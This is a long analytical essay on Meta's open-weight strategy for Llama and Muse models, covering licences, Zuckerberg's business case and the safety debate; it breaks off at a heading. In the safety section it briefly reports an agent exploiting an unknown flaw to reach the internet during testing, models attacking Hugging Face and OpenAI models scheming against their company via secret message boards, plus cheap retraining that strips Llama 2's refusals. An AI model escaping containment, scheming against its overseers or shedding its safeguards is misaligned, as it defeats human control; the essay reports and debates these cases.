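# Meta's Llama open-weights strategy and its role in the AI Alliance

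## What Meta released and on what terms

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and produce code. In February 2023 it began releasing Llama, a family of language models that outsiders could run for themselves. Many of its competitors sell access to their models but keep the models on their own computers. In December 2023 Meta joined IBM in launching the AI Alliance, a coalition to promote open AI. In April 2026 Meta launched a successor family, Muse, and kept it closed. It began publishing some of the Muse models in August 2026.

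### What it means to publish the weights

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. The weights hold what the model has learned. A fairly short program can use them by converting a user's request into numbers, running those numbers through the weights and converting the result back into text.

A company with a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets developers send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The company can log what customers do, refuse some requests, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. People can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the maker has none of these controls over the downloaded copies.

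The recipient can run the model anywhere, from a rented data centre to a laptop, without sending any data to Meta, as Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) stresses. The recipient can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, might turn a general model into one for medical notes. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The recipient can also compress the weights. Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion weights, would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta reduced that to under 20, mainly by storing each weight in four bits, so the model fits on a single consumer graphics card.

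Meta cannot reverse the release once people have downloaded the weights. Under its *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, a user who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model, but the weights are an ordinary file that Meta cannot disable remotely. Meta would have to learn of the breach, find out who holds the copy and, if that person refused to delete it, go to court in California. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have the weights can keep them and make more copies.

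### The releases, 2023 to 2026

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists the model's terms as research only, with no commercial use. Researchers had to apply for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a file-sharing download, and after that, requiring applications did little to control who could get the model.

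Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, with up to 70 billion weights, and this time Meta allowed commercial use. Llama 3 came in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, in versions of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Meta trained the largest on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and conceded that the average developer would find a model of that size challenging. Even after Meta reduced each weight from 16 bits to 8, the 405-billion version needs an entire server.

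In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with 109 and 400 billion weights. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network consists of many parallel parts called "experts" and each token (a word or a fragment of one) passes through only a few of them. Each model therefore uses only 17 billion of its weights per token. This saves computation but not memory, since all the experts must stay loaded in case they are needed for the next token.

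Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, a year later, on 8 April 2026. It was the first product of the company's new Superintelligence Labs, and it was closed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* that people could try it on Meta's site with a Facebook or Instagram login, but only selected users had access to the API.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a distilled model trained on data that the closed Muse Spark models had generated. On 15 October, the company released Muse Spark Open, an open-weights version of its flagship model. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, which it had shipped in August, and gave it extra safety training because a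 downloaded copy runs without the filters around Meta's own services.

Meta promoted Muse Spark Open as a desktop model that runs on two linked Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At sixteen bits per weight the model would take up about 1,600 gigabytes, so the pair can hold only a compressed copy. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) pointed out that on 21 October Apple had not yet delivered the machines and nobody knew their final price. Most users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, so the terms for hosting companies matter more than they did for the smaller Llamas.

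*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had just launched Muse Wonder, a model more advanced than Muse Spark Open, and is keeping it proprietary.

### The licences

Meta released Llama 2 and its successors under its own "community licences". Subject to several conditions, these let users copy, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, and own any modifications they make.

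The best-known condition of the Llama licence applies to very large companies. A company needs a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may grant or refuse that licence "in its sole discretion". Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to have studied its competitors and wanted "a little bit of control" over who used the model.

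Meta applies the clause by counting a company's users once per version, at release. A company that had 100 million users in June 2023 and has 800 million today keeps its right to Llama 2, a reading that a Meta spokesperson confirmed in 2023. Each new version brings a new count, so the same company could need permission for the next Llama. A company over the limit does not need Meta's permission to use a finished product it buys with Llama inside. The clause has led to deals at least as much as to exclusion. Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure were among the partners that offered Llama 3.1 on its first day, presumably by agreement with Meta.

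A second condition, in the Llama 2 licence, barred anyone from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A firm that trained its own small model on 100,000 sample answers written by Llama 2, which is ordinary distillation, would have breached the licence. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) marks every word that changed between the two licences. Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule: anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and then distributes it must begin its name with "Llama". The rule doesn't apply to models kept inside a firm. Companies with legal departments had more to gain from the change than researchers, who had largely ignored the ban by Willison's account and were mostly relieved of legal doubt.

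Every community licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy. The policy prohibits crimes such as fraud and trafficking, as well as some lawful work, including military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. By the time of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users also had to promise not to circumvent the model's safety measures or switch on functions that Meta had disabled.

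Meta also put its restriction on Europeans in these policies. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has no clause about Europe, but the accompanying policy withholds the rights to Llama 3.2's multimodal models, which take images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. They may still use the text-only models and products that others have built on the multimodal ones. The same rule affected more of Llama 4, because both Scout and Maverick are multimodal.

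Meta used none of these terms for Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence and keep the notices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". One small effect is already visible on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where *Optime 30B*, by the user arpecious, reproduces Muse Glimmer's documentation under a name that contains neither "Muse" nor "Meta". Under the Llama 3.1 rules, a derivative's name would have had to start with "Llama".

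Muse Spark Open has another new license, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. According to Riley's more detailed account, developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software without a fee, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over twelve months. Riley also reports that products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and that military and critical infrastructure uses remain prohibited.

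### Three companies, four models

Three hypothetical companies plan to use Llama in ways that comply with all the use policies. The first is a start-up with little revenue that wants to build an app. The second rents out models over the internet and takes in $50 million a year. The third is a social platform that competes with Meta and has had 800 million monthly users since before Llama 2 came out.

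| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start-up** | Free, but may not train other language models on the outputs | Free; may train on the outputs, with "Llama" in the name of any model it distributes | Free | Free, with the label |
| **Hosting company** | Free to host | Free to host, with "Built with Llama" on display | Free to host | Needs an agreement with Meta |
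| **Rival platform** | Needs Meta's permission | Needs Meta's permission | Free | Free in its own products; needs an agreement to sell hosting |

The differences hardly affect the start-up, unless it wants to train its own model on Llama 2's answers. For the other two companies, Meta has nearly reversed its terms. The Llama licences stopped the rival but not the hosting company. Under the Muse Model License, the rival can put Muse Spark Open into its apps, but the hosting company has to negotiate. Two entries in the last column depend on Riley's account, which mentions no limit on the number of users and appears to base the threshold on a company's total revenue. If Meta counted only revenue from hosting the model, the company with $50 million might stay below the threshold.

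### Is Llama "open source"?

Meta called Llama open source from Llama 2 onwards. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, objected at once. Its definition forbids a licence to discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. Llama 2 breaks both rules, because the 700-million clause excludes a group of companies and the use policy excludes whole fields. The later exclusion of Europeans also discriminates against a group.

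Meta also falls far short of the definition for AI systems that the OSI added in October 2024. As IntuitionLabs summarises it, the maker must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3.1 gave the proportions of its data, which Willison quotes as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but nobody could rebuild the model from these figures. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what makers disclose, found that nothing is known about the data, which is a little too harsh given that Meta published these proportions.

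Meta has never really argued that Llama passes these tests. In 2023, its spokesperson described the Llama 2 licence as "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. In 2024, the company responded to the new definition by saying that there is no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions, made for software, do not capture the complexity of current models.

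Meta has a point about training data. A programmer needs source code to change a piece of software, but a developer can change Llama a great deal by fine-tuning the weights, without seeing the original data. It is therefore debatable whether the weights or the data are the equivalent of source code. That argument doesn't apply to the user cap or the banned fields, which are ordinary licence conditions that the OSI would also reject in the licence for a spreadsheet program. Muse Glimmer's licence has no such conditions, so only the question of data remains. That question is awkward because much of the data came from a closed model.

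Meta's wording has since changed, though not everywhere. Its October 2026 announcement described Muse Spark Open as an "open-weight" model, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers and published the same day, recommended it as "a top open source choice for safety".

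## Zuckerberg's business case and how it held up

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* with the release of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 to explain why Meta gives its models away. Part of the essay concerns safety, but much of the rest is about money, and Zuckerberg was unusually direct about what Meta hoped to gain. Two years later, *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) still recommended it as one of the clearest accounts of why Meta releases open models.

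### The argument of July 2024

Zuckerberg began his argument with Unix, an operating system that several large technology companies once sold in their own closed versions. Linux became popular as an alternative because it was free and developers could change its code. It eventually overtook the closed versions and now runs most cloud servers and most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama in the role of Linux.

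The analogy between Llama and Linux is loose in one respect. A programmer who improves Linux can send the change back, and everyone's copy gets better. Someone who fine-tunes Llama for medical notes ends up with a separate set of weights, which Meta can't easily merge into the next Llama. Outsiders mostly improve the software and hardware around the model.

Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, and Zuckerberg described working under Apple's rules and fees as one of his formative experiences. He did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a competitor's model in the same way. That is a good reason for Meta to train its own model, but not to publish it, since a private model would also avoid that dependence.

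Zuckerberg argued for publishing Llama because a model needs an ecosystem of tools, chips tuned to run it, cheaper ways of serving it and connections to other software. If only Meta used Llama, he said, nobody else would build these things and Llama would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix. Muse Spark Open had this kind of ecosystem at launch. Meta listed seven software packages, most of them from outside the company, that could run or adapt the model on the first day, with optimizations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

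Zuckerberg weighed these gains against two possible drawbacks and dismissed both. He expected competition to stay close, so he thought publishing any one model would not give away much of an advantage. He also wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", because selling access to models was not Meta's business. Nolan (2025) recalled this passage a year later in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

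He also had a precedent in the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers standardized on those designs, and Zuckerberg estimated that this had saved Meta billions of dollars. But Meta buys servers, so it benefits directly when more companies compete to make the same one. It trains Llama itself and pays the whole cost, so any saving has to come from the tools and chips that others develop around the model.

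### When giving a model away pays

Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheap petrol helps to sell cars, so a car maker would like petrol to be a standard product with many competing suppliers. Technology companies apply the same idea when they try to "commoditize their complements", and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Meta among the supporters of open models who have this kind of motive. Meta earns its money from advertising. If the AI inside its apps becomes cheap and standard, Meta's costs fall and no supplier can dictate terms to it.

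OpenAI and Anthropic are in the opposite position, because they sell their models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that open models will stay close enough to the best closed ones, at a fraction of the cost, to turn models into a commodity. That would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. In 2024, Meta would have seen this as a problem for other companies.

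Zuckerberg's premises amount to a condition. Releasing a model pays if

*gains from the outside ecosystem > sales lost + help given to rivals*

The gains and losses from releasing Llama should include only what the release itself changes. If developers would have built the same tools for another company's open model, those tools don't count as a gain. Similarly, Meta's weights give rivals little help if they already have something as good. Zuckerberg judged that the release would lose Meta no sales and help rivals only slightly, so even modest gains from the ecosystem were enough to justify it.

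Meta did earn some money from access to Llama. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that authors brought over the use of pirated books in training, a less redacted version of a plaintiffs' filing became public in March 2025. It described agreements that gave Meta a share of revenue from companies hosting Llama. Zuckerberg had told investors in July 2023 that cloud companies reselling the model should pay Meta a portion of the revenue. The agreements are hard to reconcile with his statement about not selling access, but they weaken his conclusion less, because Meta earned this money from a model it had published.

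### From Llama 4 to a paid API

An ecosystem forms only around a model people want to use, and Llama 4 disappointed many of them. When it came out in April 2025, a version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When the version developers could download was ranked later, it came 32nd. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reception of the whole Llama family as "middling", both among users and on independent rankings.

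Meta then set up its Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". On an earnings call that week he added that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. That commercial argument seems weak now that Meta has published Muse Spark Open, which has twice as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

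Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, was more competitive than Llama 4 had been. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it scored 52 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in April 2026, which put it in the top five, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was even more proprietary at launch than the models its rivals sold, because its API was limited to selected partners.

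The software engineer Osmani found that many developers who had built on Llama felt this as a loss, though he thought Meta could still repair the damage. Their reaction matters to the business case because Zuckerberg had written in 2024 that Llama would become a standard by staying open "generation after generation". Developers choosing a model to build on for several years now had to consider that Meta might change its mind.

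In July 2026 Meta opened the Meta Model API to developers in the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. The hosting agreements had already brought in some money indirectly. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models.

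He also complained that other labs' prices had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidize its models from advertising, while labs that rely on API fees and subscriptions can't, though at least one comparable OpenAI model still cost less to run. Like the Llama releases, selling a closed model this cheaply pushes down the price of AI and squeezes the companies that depend on selling it, but it doesn't require Meta to publish anything.

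Meta also did not recreate the kind of dependence that Zuckerberg resented in Apple's case. Its API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers should be able to leave about as easily as they start. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) promises developers that a "two-line change" is enough to start.

By September Meta had added a cheaper "contributor" tier. The venture capitalist Tunguz describes it as charging $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, and letting Meta train future models on the customer's data, which the standard tier doesn't allow. The discount is 92% on input and 95% on output, so Meta evidently values the data highly. Customers who run downloaded weights send Meta no data, which is another disadvantage of openness for Meta that the 2024 essay left out.

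Even with as much API traffic as OpenAI, Meta would earn only about 4% as much from its API as from advertising. A comparison by Cloutier and colleagues implies that OpenAI's API handled about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026. If Meta had the same traffic and charged its standard input price for every token, it would take in $25 million a day, or about $2.3 billion a quarter. Output tokens would raise that figure and contributor discounts would lower it. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.36 billion, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

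That is still more than in 2024, when the figure was zero, and Meta now has less cash to spare. PPC Land reports that Meta's capital spending rose from $17.01 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which left $784 million of free cash flow. Meta therefore has reason to care about a few billion dollars of extra sales.

The case for release had therefore weakened on all three terms of the condition. Llama 4 had reduced the likely gains from the ecosystem, Muse Spark was more worth copying, and Meta now had something to sell. Protecting sales probably wasn't the only reason Meta kept Muse Spark closed, since it did so three months before opening the paid API to developers generally. But the private preview for partners suggests it already had customers in mind.

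### The return to open weights

Zuckerberg prepared the ground for a return to open weights in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, on 28 July 2026. He asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, or whether everyone would have access to it. He appealed to individual empowerment and a balance of power, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He said little about Meta's commercial interests.

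On 10 August, the day Muse Glimmer came out, Zuckerberg published a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which added an argument about competition. He predicts that open models will account for a large share of the world's AI use and argues that the United States and its allies should lead in making them. He supports export controls on chips but opposes restrictions on using foreign open models. He writes that American developers are at a disadvantage because they face more restrictions on training data, and that Washington should remove those restrictions.

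Zuckerberg asks for similar freedom in distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that Anthropic had accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing so. A company trying to catch up gains more from this freedom than the leader does. Meta didn't always hold to the principle itself, since its Llama 2 licence banned using the model's outputs to improve other language models.

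Zuckerberg also writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. In 2024, however, he argued that publishing a model gave up little advantage because the competition was so close. The two claims are compatible if a model loses most of its competitive value within months, and Meta's timetable is consistent with that. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August and published the weights in mid-October, when it was already selling version 1.3.

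Customers' priorities had changed too. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* explains Meta's return to open weights by citing the rising cost of running AI and large companies' desire to control their models. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) also describes businesses growing wary of their AI bills while Chinese start-ups led in open weights. Keeping weights closed protects fewer sales in such a market, because customers who object to the price can download a Chinese model. It also withholds less from rivals, who can download the same model.

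Wang has said that users may start with a small model and then scale up. On that account, some people who try Muse Glimmer for free on a laptop will later pay for a larger Muse model, so releasing it might even add to sales. Meta also protects itself at the top end by requiring large hosting companies to have a commercial agreement to sell Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, has put a similar condition on Kimi K3, with the same $20 million revenue threshold.

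### How the forecasts turned out

In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. Llama 4 was the only new generation that year, and Meta then replaced the Llama family.

Llama 3.1 was close to the high point for open models generally. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index and the day the open model's weights became public.

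| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, is the only open model that was closer to the frontier at release than Llama 3.1 had been. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag measured this way grows until the next open release. The measure also excludes anything closed labs have not made public. Open models have therefore kept pace with a fast-moving frontier for more than two years, but they haven't overtaken it as Linux overtook Unix.

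Meta no longer leads even among American makers of open models. It launched Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date, but by early December Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, as the most capable.

Zuckerberg also forecast that Llama 3.1 would mark the point when most developers began to use mainly open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives this some support. In a survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, including 50% who used both. Since only 29% used open models exclusively, the forecast would be right only if more than two-fifths of those who used both relied mainly on open ones, and the survey doesn't show whether they did. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production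 than closed ones.

In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Seven of the eight were Chinese. The figures cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, whose users have already chosen a service that makes switching easy and so probably favour cheap open models more than the average business does. Even so, most developers who moved to open models didn't move to Meta's.

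Large American companies have made the same choice. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Like Zuckerberg, the chairs wanted to build up American open models. They also wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, and Zuckerberg had argued against restrictions of that kind.

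Llama did have a large following. Meta announced in March 2025 that the family had passed a billion downloads, though that count includes repeated and automated downloads and is weak evidence of who still uses a model. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models better shows how Meta's position changed. Four of its first seven entries, which run from February 2023 to July 2024, are Llama models. It lists no later Meta model, not even Llama 4.

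The ecosystem part of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument has held up rather well, though Meta is not the only company to benefit. Outsiders did build the tools, and many now run Chinese models as readily as Meta's. Meta can use these tools whether or not it publishes anything, so its own releases now add less to what it gains from the tools.

### Principle or tactic?

Zuckerberg's defenders can point out that he never promised to publish everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in what AI could do might make release unwise. When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, he announced that the Muse family would also include open models, and it now does. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) called the August essay self-serving but agreed with him about open-source AI and the danger of centralization.

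Others think Meta favours openness when it is behind its competitors. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have been trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treats the return to open models as another restart of a struggling strategy.

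Being behind can't fully explain Meta's choices, though, because Meta was well behind after Llama 4 and then closed its models. What it had to sell explains them better. Until 2025 Meta had no paid API to protect, and it published its best models. In 2026 it had a competitive model and kept it closed, then began to publish older or smaller models while selling newer ones. This doesn't make Zuckerberg insincere, because his 2024 case always rested on Meta's interests, and those interests changed. But developers can't treat the case as a promise about Meta's best model. Muse Wonder, which Meta is keeping proprietary, will be a good test, because publishing it while it is still Meta's strongest model would cost the company much more than waiting until a successor is on sale.

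## Whether open models are safer

Meta's commercial interests explain much about when it published its models, but they don't determine whether a release is safe. AI companies disagreed about the danger from the start. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, while OpenAI, which had once published its models, had come to think that doing so was "just not wise" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

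### LeCun's case for openness

Meta's best-known advocate of openness in the Llama years was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and the company's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In his September 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he introduced himself as both a Meta scientist and a professor at New York University (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* reports that he argued for the free exchange of ideas, scientific papers, code and "trained models". Academics already share the first three, and LeCun wanted them to share models too.

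In February 2024 he explained his political reasons more fully to Time magazine, saying that people would come to get nearly everything they read through AI systems and that nobody should depend on a closed product for that. He wanted AI to be shared infrastructure, like the open software that runs much of the internet, so that people in different countries could adapt it to their own languages and values. In an October 2023 post to the physicist Max Tegmark, which the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. If they and the people warning of doom succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI".

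Open weights give users some protection, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it even if the maker raises its prices, changes the model's political slant or goes out of business. LeCun wants this permanence, which worries his opponents. But few organizations can afford to train such a model, so everyone still depends on a handful of companies for new ones.

LeCun also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous".

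The argument that public scrutiny makes open models safer comes from open source software, where many programmers read the code, one of them spots an error, and everyone installs the corrected version. It applies only partly to AI. Outsiders can freely test an open model and study its inner workings, which the makers of closed models seldom allow. But nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read code, and correcting a fault usually takes more training. Anyone who wants to exploit the fault can also keep the old copy. Scrutiny therefore helps a lot when users want the model to behave well, but much less when they want to misuse it.

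LeCun also thought language models were too limited to justify restricting research. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In the Time interview, he said that language models couldn't really reason and couldn't plan beyond what they had been trained on.

By late 2026 that description no longer fit. When Meta tested Muse Spark Open on desktop computers, the model fixed bugs in a real iPhone app, added features and built the result. It also went through video footage frame by frame in a professional editing program and extracted the strongest moments. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), an OpenAI agent had found a previously unknown software flaw that summer and used it to reach the internet during a security test.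 LeCun may still be right that these systems learn far less efficiently than a cat, but a model doesn't need to understand the physical world as well as a cat does to break into a computer network.

### Zuckerberg's two kinds of harm

Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay relied less on the limits of current models. He divided the harm AI might do into unintentional and intentional. Harm is unintentional when the person running the model means none, as when the model gives bad health advice or, in more speculative scenarios, pursues a goal at humanity's expense. Zuckerberg thought unintentional harm covered most of what people fear about AI, including most of the catastrophic scenarios, and that open models would be safer in this respect because more people could examine them.

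Intentional harm is harder for Zuckerberg to address, because openness gives the model to people who want to misuse it. He argued that since models learn from information already on the internet, the starting question should be whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with a quick web search.

This was a reasonable starting point for a chatbot that answered questions in 2024. Even then, a chatbot could do things a search engine couldn't, such as combining documents, explaining them to a beginner and suggesting why an attempt had failed. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the safety policy it published in April 2026, lists summarizing technical information for non-experts among the abilities that could help small groups acquire biological or chemical weapons. An agent can also carry out the steps itself.

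Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise new kinds of harm. He wanted governments and large institutions to have the same generation of models by then, and far more computing power, so that they could hold weaker attackers in check. His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch less sophisticated actors who use smaller ones. He thought secrecy would fail against hostile states because the weights fit on a thumb drive and spies could steal them.

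### The balance of power

In the August 2026 essay on Meta's site, Zuckerberg applies this idea to nearly every danger from AI. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

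Zuckerberg also argues that nobody can build a single superintelligence that is benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He would rather have many agents, each loyal to its own user, that compete and check one another as people and businesses do. He writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raise.

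Some recent evidence supports Zuckerberg's view on cybersecurity. He notes that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked during testing, used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities. Open models suit that work because no provider can block a request that looks like an attack. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, otherwise a harsh critic of the essay, also thinks shared access to open AI will help protect voting systems and benefits infrastructure.

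But most of Zuckerberg's argument supports wide access, which doesn't require open weights. A cheap or free closed model would also put legal advice on everyone's phone. Open weights add independence from the maker, which matters most to people who distrust Meta. Zuckerberg also treats wide distribution and extreme concentration as nearly the only options, though governments could require outside audits, make companies liable for damage or restrict particular uses.

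Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. It cites the revelation that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. A world of competing agents is safe for people only if the agents serve their users.

Zuckerberg expects that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use them, developers must have solved the problem. This answer is weak, because people adopt plenty of products with faults they can't see, and an agent might behave well until it had a reason not to. He also concedes that an AI system improving itself could learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants AI labs and cloud companies to devote most of their computing power to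 people's own goals. Yet he writes that any lab that holds back from self-improvement will fall behind, which gives each lab a reason to break the arrangement.

### The case against release

A developer can't control downloaded copies of its model, which matters most if someone discovers a dangerous ability after the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, recognizes that open-weight models benefit research and people with few resources. It also warns that developers can't recall released models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

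Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and usually put filters around them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and undo much of the refusal behavior with some further training. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research retrained a version of Llama 2 in this way for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A safety assessment of an open release therefore has to cover what the model can do without its safeguards.

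Zuckerberg replies that defenders have more resources. In cybersecurity this may be true in the long run, if AI makes most software verifiably secure. Until then, a defender has to find and repair every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. A large bank can do these repairs much faster than a rural hospital, which stays exposed until it installs the available patches. Society may have far more computing power than the attacker but use little of it to protect the hospital.

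The argument is even weaker in biology. Superior computing power might help to design a vaccine quickly, but someone still has to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spreads. The courtroom comparison fails here because a court has a judge and gives both sides time to respond. Zuckerberg seems to see the difficulty, since his proposals for biology are to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new cures.

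He adds that harmful uses of this kind have been rare, and that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", society should adjust its strategy. That is sensible advice for closed models, but with an open model, the first harmful example may come too late to change the copies already in circulation. I think this is the most serious gap in his case.

Official advice in the United States has so far favoured openness. In July 2024, a week after the release of Llama 3.1, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act. By August 2026 the Trump administration was planning voluntary safety tests for advanced models. It told developers that the tests would not cover open-weight models, Claims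 Journal reports.

Some critics object to more than the release of weights. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control AI far more capable than people. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI, whether or not companies release their models.

### Meta's thresholds for release

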